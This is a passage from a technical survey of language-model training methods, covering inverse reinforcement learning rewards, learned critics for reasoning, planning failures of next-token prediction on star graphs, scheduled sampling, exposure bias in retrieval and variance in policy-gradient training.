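| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The near-zero figures for maximum likelihood are a weak baseline, because the reward formula depends on the absolute level of the logits, which ordinary training does not constrain. A fairer baseline would be the log-probability that the maximum-likelihood model assigns to the whole answer.

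The correlation of 0.64 may also overstate how well the reward distinguishes good summaries from bad ones, because the total reward includes the value of the prompt. Posts that are easy to summarise could have both high prompt values and high scores, which would produce a correlation even if the reward could not distinguish good and bad summaries of the same post. Ranking several summaries of the same post would remove this effect.

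Wulfmeier and colleagues think the correlation is weak on GSM8K because the benchmark scores only the final number. An otherwise sensible solution can contain one wrong digit, and the rewards for all the other tokens then hide the mistake.

### Three explanations for IQ-Learn's gains

IQ-Learn might help because its penalty carries information about later tokens back to earlier ones, because it prevents overfitting, or because the χ² divergence suits text better than the forward KL.

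The entropy-bonus comparison rules out one simple explanation, that the penalty only flattens each next-token distribution. Wulfmeier and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that the penalty uses sequence information, since it depends on the next prefix and the bonus does not. But many other regularisers also differ from an entropy bonus. Wulfmeier and colleagues report neither a test on text with the discount γ set to zero, which would remove the link to the next prefix, nor a comparison with common remedies for overfitting such as dropout or label smoothing.

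The results on small subsets of XSUM and on translation both favour regularisation. In translation without rollouts, the PaLM 2 model scored 26.9 BLEU on the development set when λ was zero, which is ordinary maximum likelihood. It scored between 28.9 and 29.2 at every tested value of λ from 0.05 to 1, so a twentyfold change in the penalty's weight made almost no difference. This would be expected if the benefit came from fixing the level of the logits, which even a weak penalty can do. However, a network that had learned to predict the value of the next prefix very accurately would also be insensitive to λ, because its penalty would be near zero.

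The translation gain is too large to be noise. Adding rollouts should have no effect when λ is zero, so the differences among the three λ = 0 runs, which scored 32.3, 32.8 and 32.3 on the test set, indicate the size of the noise. Choosing λ on the development set gives a test score of 34.6 without rollouts.

Memorisation probably does not explain the gain either, even though Wulfmeier and colleagues say they stopped training the likelihood model early because it overfitted. The dataset has 285 million examples, and each update used 16. Their training runs lasted less than a week, so one pass through the data would have required more than 29 updates per second. The model therefore probably trained on few examples more than once. It may instead have fitted peculiarities of the training corpus that the test texts do not share.

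There is the least evidence on the choice of divergence. GAIL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and IQ-Learn uses χ², but the two methods also differ in their use of rollouts, their networks and their stability. Neither Wulfmeier and colleagues nor Cundy and Ermon trained the same language model with the same algorithm under several divergences, and Cundy and Ermon leave that comparison to future work.

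*Beyond Imitation* (2025) adds a theoretical reason to doubt that the inverse reinforcement learning framework alone explains the gains. It shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to IQ-Learn's reduced objective without discounting, under standard assumptions. A likelihood-trained model therefore already contains a reward for every token, which the paper extracts and uses for further reinforcement learning. If ordinary fine-tuning is a case of the framework, any advantage of IQ-Learn must come from what a particular version adds, such as the squared penalty or the discount.

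### When judging is easier than writing

A separate reward model could help for a different reason. When fine-tuning on human preferences, developers often train a reward model on pairs of texts, then use it to train a policy on its own rollouts. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this usually works better than training the policy directly on the pairs, even though the reward model cannot contain any information about people's preferences beyond what is in the pairs.

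They prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward models can express exactly the same preferences as the policies. They also prove that the linear form of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to prefer demonstrated texts to its own samples, has the same average gradient as supervised fine-tuning. The samples contribute nothing to this average because the model's probabilities always sum to one, so it cannot make all of its own texts less likely at once.

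In experiments, however, the indirect route performed better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise online posts, using the same preference data and optimiser for both routes. For the direct route, they trained the policy on the human-labelled pairs. For the indirect route, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post, and trained the policy on the best and worst of them. The indirect route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher over a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for sampling barely raised it, which counts against the idea that more of the model's own samples simply make optimisation easier.

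They propose that rewards help when judging a text is simpler than writing it. In the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, checking the answer (7 − 8/8) × 4 takes three operations, but finding it may take a long search. If a network needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule, it can learn to judge before it has seen enough data to learn to write. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all policies.

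Swamy and colleagues tested this by removing the difference in difficulty between judging and writing summaries. For two-word summaries, the indirect route gained only about one percentage point. This is weak support, because such short texts also leave little room for errors to accumulate. In their other test, they kept the summaries at normal length but scored them by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human summary. To judge by this rule, a model must have learned the human summary, which makes writing a high-scoring one trivial. The indirect route gained nothing in this test. If its usual advantage came from training on the model's own prefixes, some of it should have remained.

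These experiments used preferences, so applying the explanation to demonstrations is an extrapolation. The explanation also fits some inverse reinforcement learning methods better than others. GAIL trains a separate discriminator, which could learn a simple rule for judging. Offline IQ-Learn has no separate discriminator and treats the language model's logits as values. Swamy and colleagues point out that learning such values amounts to learning the policy itself and is just as hard. Their explanation therefore cannot account for the gains from offline IQ-Learn.

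### Learning to reason from answers alone

Reasoning tasks might benefit from judging, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Developers usually train reasoning by reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the verifier with a critic that learns from expert answers.

The RARO method trains on questions and expert answers, without written reasoning. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic receives the policy's answer and the expert's, reasons about them, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert's answer, the policy earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and both earn a partial reward for a tie. The same network serves as policy and critic. A store of the policy's earlier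 answers keeps the critic from forgetting how to recognize mistakes that the policy has stopped making.

Cai and colleagues derive the method from maximum likelihood. The likelihood of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many chains to compute that sum. A learned reward offers an indirect way to raise the likelihood.

They tested Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: Countdown, in which the model must make 24 from four numbers; DeepMath, a broad collection of mathematics problems; and writing poems. The table shows accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath. For poems, it shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

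| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because RARO's models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model reached 40.7% regardless of its token budget, while RARO reached 33.1% with 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096. Much of RARO's advantage therefore comes from teaching the model to use reasoning that the demonstrations do not contain.

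A better comparison is with the model rewarded for how probable its reasoning makes the expert's answer, because that model also reasons before it answers. If the reward is the log-probability, the average reward is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the answer, so this baseline approximates maximum likelihood with hidden reasoning. RARO beat this baseline by 8 points on DeepMath and by 52 on Countdown.

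Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities were too uninformative to guide learning. Countdown problems often have several correct solutions, too. The probability-based reward favours only the expert's solution, whereas a critic that checks the arithmetic can accept any correct one.

An ablation on DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model supports the idea that the critic checks answers. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic had to judge without reasoning first, about the same as supervised fine-tuning at 35.7%. Removing the store of earlier answers lowered accuracy to 35.4%, and having the critic judge each answer alone lowered it to 36.9%. Using separate networks for the policy and critic lowered it by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

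The critic is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each DeepMath question 16 times and used the critic to choose among the answers in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%.

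## Whether next-token training can learn to look ahead

In a puzzle such as Countdown, the first number in an answer is right only if it can lead to a full solution. Critics often say that a language model trained to predict one token at a time cannot look ahead like this. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that this criticism combines two charges.

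One criticism of next-token prediction is that a model with a small error rate at every token will probably make a mistake somewhere when it generates a long text. This is the compounding error behind LeCun's formula, and it assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well. Another criticism is that if the true prefix reveals part of the answer during training, the model may never learn the right next-token rule, even for the kind of text it trained on.

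### A path through a star

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested the second charge with a path-finding task. Several arms of equal length lead from a start node, and the goal is the last node of one arm. Suppose the arms are 7 → 3 → 9 → 5 and 7 → 1 → 8 → 2. The prompt lists the six edges in random order, then names the start, 7, and the goal, 5. The correct answer is "7 3 9 5".

The only real choice is the node after 7. It is easy to find by working backwards, since only 9 leads to 5 and only 3 leads to 9. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must trace the route before it writes 3. Teacher forcing gets in the way as follows:

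1. When the model predicts 9, the true prefix "7 3" is part of its input, so it can simply look up the edge that starts at 3. It can find 5 from 9 in the same way. Neither lookup uses the goal.
2. The network learns this lookup quickly. The log loss on those tokens falls almost to zero, and they stop contributing to the gradient.
3. Only the node after the start still has a substantial loss. To predict it, the network has to chain several backward lookups. If one of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so partial progress does not lower the loss.

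Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's face. They argue informally that learning the rest requires a search through exponentially many combinations of operations. With 10 candidate operations for each of four steps, only one combination in 10,000 would work.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 graphs. All three learned the training set perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, or 50% for two arms and 20% for five. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

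Neither exposure bias nor compounding error can explain this failure. The model fails at the first node, when the prefix is still just the prompt, and it completes the path almost perfectly if given that node.

Bachmann and Nagarajan say that checking and backtracking can repair compounding errors but not a failure of training, which is too strong a claim for their own task. A model that picks one of five arms at random has a 99% chance of finding the goal at least once in 20 attempts, and a program can easily check where each path ends. The claim is more convincing for tasks with many such choices, because a random guess at ten choices with five options each succeeds about once in ten million attempts.

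### Changing what the model has to predict

Two changes to training helped, which supports this account of the failure. The first, teacherless training, replaces the true answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. In most settings this was so hard that the models couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. They learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if they were working backwards.

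The second change was to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. Each step then needs only one lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. This version still uses teacher forcing and the ordinary next-token loss, so the failure depends on the order in which the path is written.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that predicting one extra token can be enough for a model to learn to plan. They added output layers that predict later tokens during training, then ignored those layers during generation. On graphs with two arms and five-node paths, a model trained this way on 500,000 examples reached 100% accuracy, while models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% for every size of training set.

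Their theoretical analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer suggests why. On a path of only three nodes, the extra output at the start node has to predict the goal, which appears in the prompt, so the first layer learns to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads there. With the next-token loss alone, the two layers have to learn these steps together, and the training signal for each depends on the other.

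Huang and colleagues also tested a binary tree, in which every node before the end of the path has two outgoing edges, so a simple lookup no longer reveals the next node. On this task, next-token training improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its advantage does not come only from blocking the shortcut. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy on Countdown from 60.3% to 64.9%. On 3-SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

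Other designs also avoid the problem. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which can fill in the end of a path before its beginning, reach near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) keeps left-to-right generation but makes the network run several extra steps on its internal state before it writes certain tokens. It trains those steps to predict the next several true tokens. This method beat ordinary autoregressive models on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task, though the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

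### When extra supervision gets in the way

Frydenlund (2025) gives the strongest reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers on up to 100 million newly generated graphs, which rules out memorisation. The models still could not learn the original task, even on graphs with only nine nodes. But several small changes made the task learnable, and most of these changes are compatible with teacher forcing.

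| Change in training | How it helps, according to Frydenlund |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some true nodes in the prefix | The model must sometimes follow several edges at once |
| Rank all remaining nodes of the path above other nodes, in order | Every position has targets more than one edge away |
| Name a node partway along the arm as the target | Some examples need fewer backward steps |
| Mix arms of different lengths | Short arms teach steps that long arms also need |
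| Let the arms branch during training | Choices within an arm resemble the choice at the start |

Frydenlund argues that a model learns the long backward search only if training also includes shorter versions of it. In the example, if the target is 9 instead of 5, the model needs one backward lookup to find the first node instead of two. The original task contains no such intermediate problems. Predicting the later nodes of the path could have provided them, but with the true prefix as input, the model can predict each of those nodes with a single lookup. Frydenlund calls this adulterated supervision, meaning that extra information in the input keeps the model from learning what it otherwise could from the output.

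On this view, the shortcut is not enough to cause the failure, because the models learn the task when the prompt names a closer target or when arms differ in length, even though the shortcut is still available. Frydenlund also doubts that planning is the hard part. In another experiment, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. Listing them only requires following edges, not choosing between arms, but the models solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Typically they could name the first node of an arm but not connect it to the last.

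These results refute the claim that decoder-only models cannot learn the task by next-token training. They don't show that such training is efficient, because each change stopped working as the graphs grew. In an *FAQ* on the original paper, Nagarajan expects that training on a mixture of graph sizes would make the task solvable, and draws a more modest lesson, that next-token training may waste supervision already in the data. He also accepts that the striking failure depends on the graphs' arms never branching, which is unlike language.

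Later work by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, also weakens the argument about exponential search. They trained a model to memorise the edges of one fixed graph, so that the prompt only had to name the goal. They also trained it on the paths to some goals and tested it on others. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the model chose the right first node with accuracy as high as 100%, even when no other token of the path contributed to the loss.

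Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network had given nodes on the same arm similar internal representations while memorising single edges. Choosing the first node then takes one comparison with the goal instead of a chain of lookups. A single hard token can therefore be learnable if other training has already organised the relevant knowledge. This does not help with a graph that appears for the first time in the prompt.

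### Where the future enters the next-token distribution

While these experiments all concern what training finds, Blondel and colleagues ask what the best possible next-token model would contain. They compare autoregressive models with energy-based models, which give each complete text *y* a score R(*y*) and make its probability proportional to exp R(*y*). An energy-based model looks ahead by construction because the score depends on the whole text, but computing a probability requires summing over all possible texts.

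Blondel and colleagues show how to turn such scores into the logits of an autoregressive model. The score of a complete text can be divided among its tokens or assigned entirely to the last one. A token's logit is its part of the score plus the soft value of the prefix it leads to. This soft value is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits at that prefix. It is not discounted, and it is zero once the text has ended. Subtracting it from the logit recovers the token's part of the score, so the mapping works in both directions.

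Suppose every text consists of three tokens, each "left" or "right", describing a route. A first token of "right" scores 1, and the last token of "left right right" scores 3 because that route ends at a prize. Every other token scores 0. Working back from the end gives these logits.

| Prefix | Next token | Its score | Soft value afterwards | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | 0 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 68% |
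| None | right | 1 | 1.39 | 2.39 | 32% |
| left | left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 9% |
| left | right | 0 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 91% |
| left right | left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| left right | right | 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |

After any other prefix, the two tokens are equally likely. If the probabilities depended only on the score of the first token, a model would start with "left" 27% of the time. The best model starts with "left" 68% of the time, because the soft value includes the prize two turns later. Multiplying the probabilities along the winning route gives 59%, the same probability that the route has under the energy-based model.

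Next-token training can learn these probabilities without summing over possible continuations. In a large sample of such texts, 68% open with "left", so the frequency of the first token already reflects every possible continuation. A model that sees the same prompt many times only has to match that frequency. But in the star task every prompt is new, so the network has to compute the answer from the edges.

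Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model have the same minimum expected loss if their functions are unrestricted. Teacher forcing does not change this minimum. On a new graph with two arms, a model that gives each arm a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69, while a model that finds the right arm has a loss of zero. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the model that looks ahead. In experiments with vocabularies and texts small enough for exact calculation, transformers of both kinds converged to the same loss.

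The proof does not guarantee that a network of limited size can represent the best logits, or that gradient descent will find them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens, and a network has to approximate the sum over them in a fixed number of layers. Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the two models by twice the maximum text length times the largest logit error. With a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, even an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 20, which is too large to guarantee anything about the quality of a text.

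Blondel and colleagues attribute the planning failure to the difficulty of minimizing the objective, not to the objective itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan do not dispute that an ideal next-token predictor can represent any plan. Their claim is about whether training can learn such a predictor, which the equivalence does not settle.

Measurements on language models suggest some lookahead, but not much. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well a model's internal state, while it writes out its reasoning, predicts later tokens. For the next two steps, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy declined for tokens further ahead, except on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Part of this decline would occur even if the model planned perfectly, because random sampling makes later tokens hard to predict.

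### Why reinforcement learning helps afterwards

Developers usually follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, which often improves reasoning and makes answers longer. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) explain this with another token that is very hard to predict in one step. The model must find the parity of 50 bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. A share *p* of the training examples includes the running parity after each bit, so every step is easy. The other examples include only the final answer.

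When *p* was 0.75, a transformer soon solved the task by writing long answers. When *p* was 0.25, its accuracy under greedy decoding was still 50%, no better than chance, after almost 13 million examples. Yet the model had learned to write correct long answers. Under random sampling, it wrote one about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise, so its total accuracy was 62.5%.

Greedy decoding hides this ability when *p* is below one third. A long answer always begins with the value of the first bit. A short answer, which is effectively a random bit to the model, matches that value half the time. Once the model has written that value, continuing has relative weight *p* and stopping has (1 − *p*)/2. At *p* = 0.25 these weights are 0.25 and 0.375, so greedy decoding stops after one token. Continuing becomes more likely only when *p* exceeds one third, and the transformers showed the same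 threshold.

Now suppose the developer samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. All the long answers survive but only half the short ones, so the ratio of long to short answers doubles in each round:

$$p_{n+1}=\frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

A single round raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.40, above the threshold. Crossing the threshold from 0.05 takes four rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that this procedure learns parity efficiently unless long examples are exponentially rare. In their experiments with transformers, several reinforcement learning algorithms raised accuracy to 100% within a few updates, though training sometimes failed if reinforcement learning began too early.

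Reinforcement learning helps here by making the model write a longer answer in which no step is hard to predict, though predicting the result in one step remains as hard as before. In the parity task, a decoding rule that prevented the model from stopping after one token should have worked too. Reinforcement learning also depends on having useful long answers to select. If a model for the star task writes only the path, its correct samples are identical to the original training answers, so training on them adds no intermediate steps.

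Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They left the worked solution in only 5% of the training examples. During supervised fine-tuning, the model's accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on all the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then quickly closed the gap. With further training, the model surpassed the one trained on all the solutions, and its own solutions began to differ from those in the fine-tuning data. They suggest that it was drawing on its pretraining by then, which the simple doubling of long answers does not account for.

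### Soft Teacher Forcing

If true prefixes give away too much, another option is to blur them. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, do this without generating any text. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run the model on the true text and record its predicted distribution for every token of the response.
2. Replace the input vector of each response token with a mixture of the true token's vector and the average vector under the model's prediction. A random weight, usually close to 0 or 1, determines the mixture.
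3. Run the model on the mixed input and train it to predict the true next tokens with the usual loss.

Fahes and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on worked solutions from four mathematics datasets. Scheduled sampling, the older remedy for exposure bias, replaces some true tokens with predictions instead of mixing the two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

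| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 44.7 | 14.4 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.4 | 15.0 | 59.8 | 39.5 |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.3 | 16.2 | 61.5 | 42.1 |

The gain is clearest on GSM8K, where it ranged from 2.1 to 4.1 points across seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The AQuA result is less certain because accuracy under ordinary teacher forcing varied by about four points between runs. Training takes 42% longer, but generation time is unchanged.

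Regularisation alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Adding random noise to the input vectors raised GSM8K accuracy to at most 45.6%, and label smoothing, which blurs the targets instead of the inputs, lowered it to 41.5%. Computing the soft tokens sequentially, each from the earlier ones, also worked worse once the chain grew beyond a few steps, so the improvement does not come simply from moving training closer to the conditions of generation.

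Fahes and colleagues tested the method only on mathematical fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether it teaches lookahead. The star task would be a good test. A model that cannot choose between nodes 3 and 1 gives them equal probability, so the blurred input after the start would often be close to an average of the two. To predict 9 from that input, the model would have to find the right arm, much as in two-token prediction. The rest of the path would stay easy, because the model computes each soft token from the true prefix and would already predict 9 and 5 with confidence.

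## Training on the model's own outputs

Soft Teacher Forcing blurs the true prefixes but never generates text. Other methods train the model on prefixes it has generated. No human author has continued these prefixes, so the developer needs another source for the training signal. It can come from the original text, a score for the finished output, a teacher model that grades each token, or features of a reference text.

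### Scheduled sampling keeps the old target

Scheduled sampling, the method of Bengio and colleagues, uses the original text. It works through each training text as follows:

1. Compute the model's next-token distribution after the current prefix, and add the log loss of the true token to the total.
2. With probability ε, append the true token to the prefix. Otherwise, sample a token from the model's distribution and append that instead.
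3. Move to the next position and repeat.

ε starts at 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and falls towards 0 during training. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the original procedure is sequential, because the program has to sample earlier tokens before it can compute later losses. Training is therefore much slower than with teacher forcing.

The target in step 1 causes a more serious problem. Suppose the forecaster wrote "light snow", but the model samples "heavy" as the first token. Scheduled sampling then trains the model to write "snow" after "heavy", because "snow" is the second word of the archived forecast. Under DAgger, the forecaster would instead say what should follow "heavy".

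Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, worked out what this does with unlimited data. For texts of two tokens, with P for the expert and Q for the model, the method minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{2\mid z}\|Q_{2\mid z})\big]+(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|Q_{2\mid z})\big]$$

Here *z* is the first token, and P₂ is the marginal distribution of the second token. The first two terms are those of maximum likelihood, apart from the factor ε. The last term pulls the model towards P₂ after every first token, because the target is independent of the token the model sampled.

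In practice the program treats sampled tokens as fixed inputs, so the model still learns the first token correctly. The best rule for the second token is then a mixture:

$$Q(y_2\mid z)=\varepsilon\,P(y_2\mid z)+(1-\varepsilon)\,P(y_2)$$

The forecaster writes "snow" in 35% of all texts, which gives these results.

| | ε = 1 (teacher forcing) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snow" after "heavy" | 20% | 27.5% | 35% |
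| "snow" after "light" | 50% | 42.5% | 35% |
| Total variation distance from the forecaster | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

At ε = 0.5, a perfect copy of the forecaster has a loss of 0.027 under this objective, compared with 0.013 for the model in the middle column. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent because it misses the true distribution even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model.

At ε = 0 the model ignores the prefix, so it has no exposure bias, but only in the trivial sense that He and colleagues warned about. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling pushes models towards memorising which tokens are common at each position. Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to a winning entry in an image captioning contest, and Huszár speculates that training stopped before the model reached the objective's true minimum.

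The objection applies only when the expert has a choice of outputs. If a prompt allows only one correct output, the correct second token is the same whatever the model sampled first, and the objective has the right minimum. This may be why turning off teacher forcing worked well in speech enhancement, where each noisy recording has one clean version. Free text seldom has only one correct output. Text also has an alignment problem, because if the model inserts an extra word, every later target is out of place by one position.

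*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a further criticism, from 2017, that the gradient in scheduled sampling cannot distinguish a local error from one that leads to further errors. The update penalises bad predictions after a sampled token, but it never makes that token less likely for having caused them.

### When the old labels still fit

Document retrieval avoids the problem with targets. Answering a question such as "Where was the director of this film born?" requires one passage about the film and another about the director. A chain retriever finds these passages one at a time, and its state is the question plus the passages it has already collected. If it picks a wrong passage, the right next choice is still any needed passage it hasn't collected. The training data can therefore label every state, including those that don't appear in any demonstration.

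Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, used this to measure and then reduce exposure bias. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter retriever on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each need two to four passages. On the four-passage questions, 70% of the states a teacher-forced retriever reached at its third step already contained a wrong passage.

The retriever then found a missing passage much less often, but some of those questions were also harder. To separate the two causes, Qiu and colleagues took 1,358 states that contained wrong passages and deleted those passages. The success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the retriever's own mistakes had lowered it by about 11 percentage points. Because the question and the correct passages stayed the same, this experiment isolates exposure bias more cleanly than most.

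Their remedy resembles DAgger. Before each pass through the training data, the current retriever collects passages for the training questions. The program labels each state the retriever visits with the earliest missing passage and does not penalise the other missing passages. Half the training states come from these runs and half from correct histories. The retriever trained this way found every needed passage within its top five results for 50.5% of questions, compared with 44.6% under teacher forcing. Qiu and colleagues then tested both retrievers on the same fixed set of states.

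| Wrong passages in the history | Success after teacher forcing | Success after training on visited states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| One | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 14.5% | 29.2% |

Most of the improvement is in recovering from mistakes, as the theory predicts. After the new training, deleting the wrong passages raised success by only 2.2 points.

In *S2LMR*, Hu and Ji (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on BabiLong, a benchmark that scatters a few relevant facts through very long texts. An older system, Beam Retriever, trains its later steps on the passages its earlier steps selected, even when these are wrong. Hu and Ji compared a model trained this way with a matched model trained only on correct histories. With 400,000 candidate passages, the model trained on its own selections ranked a wrong passage above the right one in 12 of 100 examples, and the matched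 model did so in 4. As the number of candidates grew from 100 to 400,000, the share of examples in which the model trained on its own selections retrieved everything correctly fell from 99.4% to 88.0%.

Hu and Ji measured those ranking errors at the first step, when the history is empty, so unfamiliar histories cannot have caused them. Noisy training for the later steps probably caused the errors by damaging parameters that the first step also uses.

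The two results are compatible. Hu and Ji's own retriever, trained on correct histories, finds all the facts for more than 95% of questions in one of BabiLong's harder tasks, even in texts of 10 million tokens, so it rarely has to recover from a mistake. The MuSiQue retriever has usually made a mistake by its third step. Qiu and colleagues also kept half of the correct histories and avoided penalising valid choices, which should limit the noise. Training on mistakes is worthwhile only if the model will encounter such mistakes and the labels after them are right.

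### One score for the whole text

A developer can score the finished output when there is no valid label for each prefix. Ranzato and colleagues' 2015 method, MIXER, trains directly on the measure used to judge the output, such as BLEU or ROUGE. On three tasks it beat several strong baselines when all models generated greedily. Both measures count words shared with a reference text, so a good paraphrase can score badly. Later systems mostly replaced them with learned rewards or programs that check the answer.

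A program cannot differentiate through the random choice of a token, so these methods estimate the gradient from samples. The usual estimator, REINFORCE, is

$$\nabla J\approx\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})$$

*R* is the score of the text and *b* is a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. If a text scores above the baseline, training makes every token in it more likely, including the bad ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long output gets only one final reward, it remains hard to know which tokens caused success or failure.

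To see how much noise this creates, suppose a text consists of H fair coin tosses and its score is the number of ones. For each token's logit, the average gradient is 0.25, but the standard deviation across samples is √(H − 1)/4. The noise is therefore about 10 times as large as the signal with 100 tokens and 100 times with 10,000. In the 10,000-token case, it takes about 10,000 samples to average the noise down to the size of the signal. If the estimator credited each token only with its own toss, every sample would give exactly 0.25.

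The same difficulty arises when the score is a divergence from another model. Part of the gradient comes from the parameters' effect on the model's own prefixes, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that sampled estimates of this part can vary widely. It replaces the KL divergence with a surrogate that avoids the problem. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) keeps the sequence-level losses and tries to reduce the variance with control variates, which are correction terms that fluctuate with the noise and cancel some of it.

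Another obstacle is that correct samples can be rare. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that the chance of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning, as in LeCun's formula. If every sample for a prompt fails, all the scores equal the baseline and the update is zero. This is one reason developers start from a model that likelihood training has already made fairly good.

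Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the final score from each prefix and uses its predictions to assign credit. *SPPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, reports that this credit assignment is unstable over long chains of thought and that the second network takes too much memory. Methods that compare several answers to the same prompt don't need the second network, but they have to generate more text. *SPPO* proposes a version of PPO that works on whole sequences.

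A model can learn from a reward while keeping the likelihood loss. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Zanette, 2026) derives suitable reinforcement learning objectives as maximum likelihood on target distributions that the model itself generates. The simplest case is to sample answers, keep the correct ones and train on them, as Tsilivis and colleagues did with parity. Because the loss stays the same throughout, one trainer can mix human-written and generated text from the start, and the developer decides which data to use and when. Zanette reports that this gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and computation than training in separate stages.

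### A teacher that grades every token

A teacher model can supply a separate signal for each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and the teacher gives its own next-token distribution after each of the student's prefixes. With θ for the student and *T* for the teacher, the standard sequence-level loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_h}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

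This is the reverse KL, and MiniLLM is an early example of the method. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that, at the sequence level, the reverse KL requires prefixes from the student and the forward KL requires prefixes from the teacher. A loss defined token by token can combine either direction of the KL with either source of prefixes.

A common version of one training step goes as follows:

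1. The student generates a response to a prompt.
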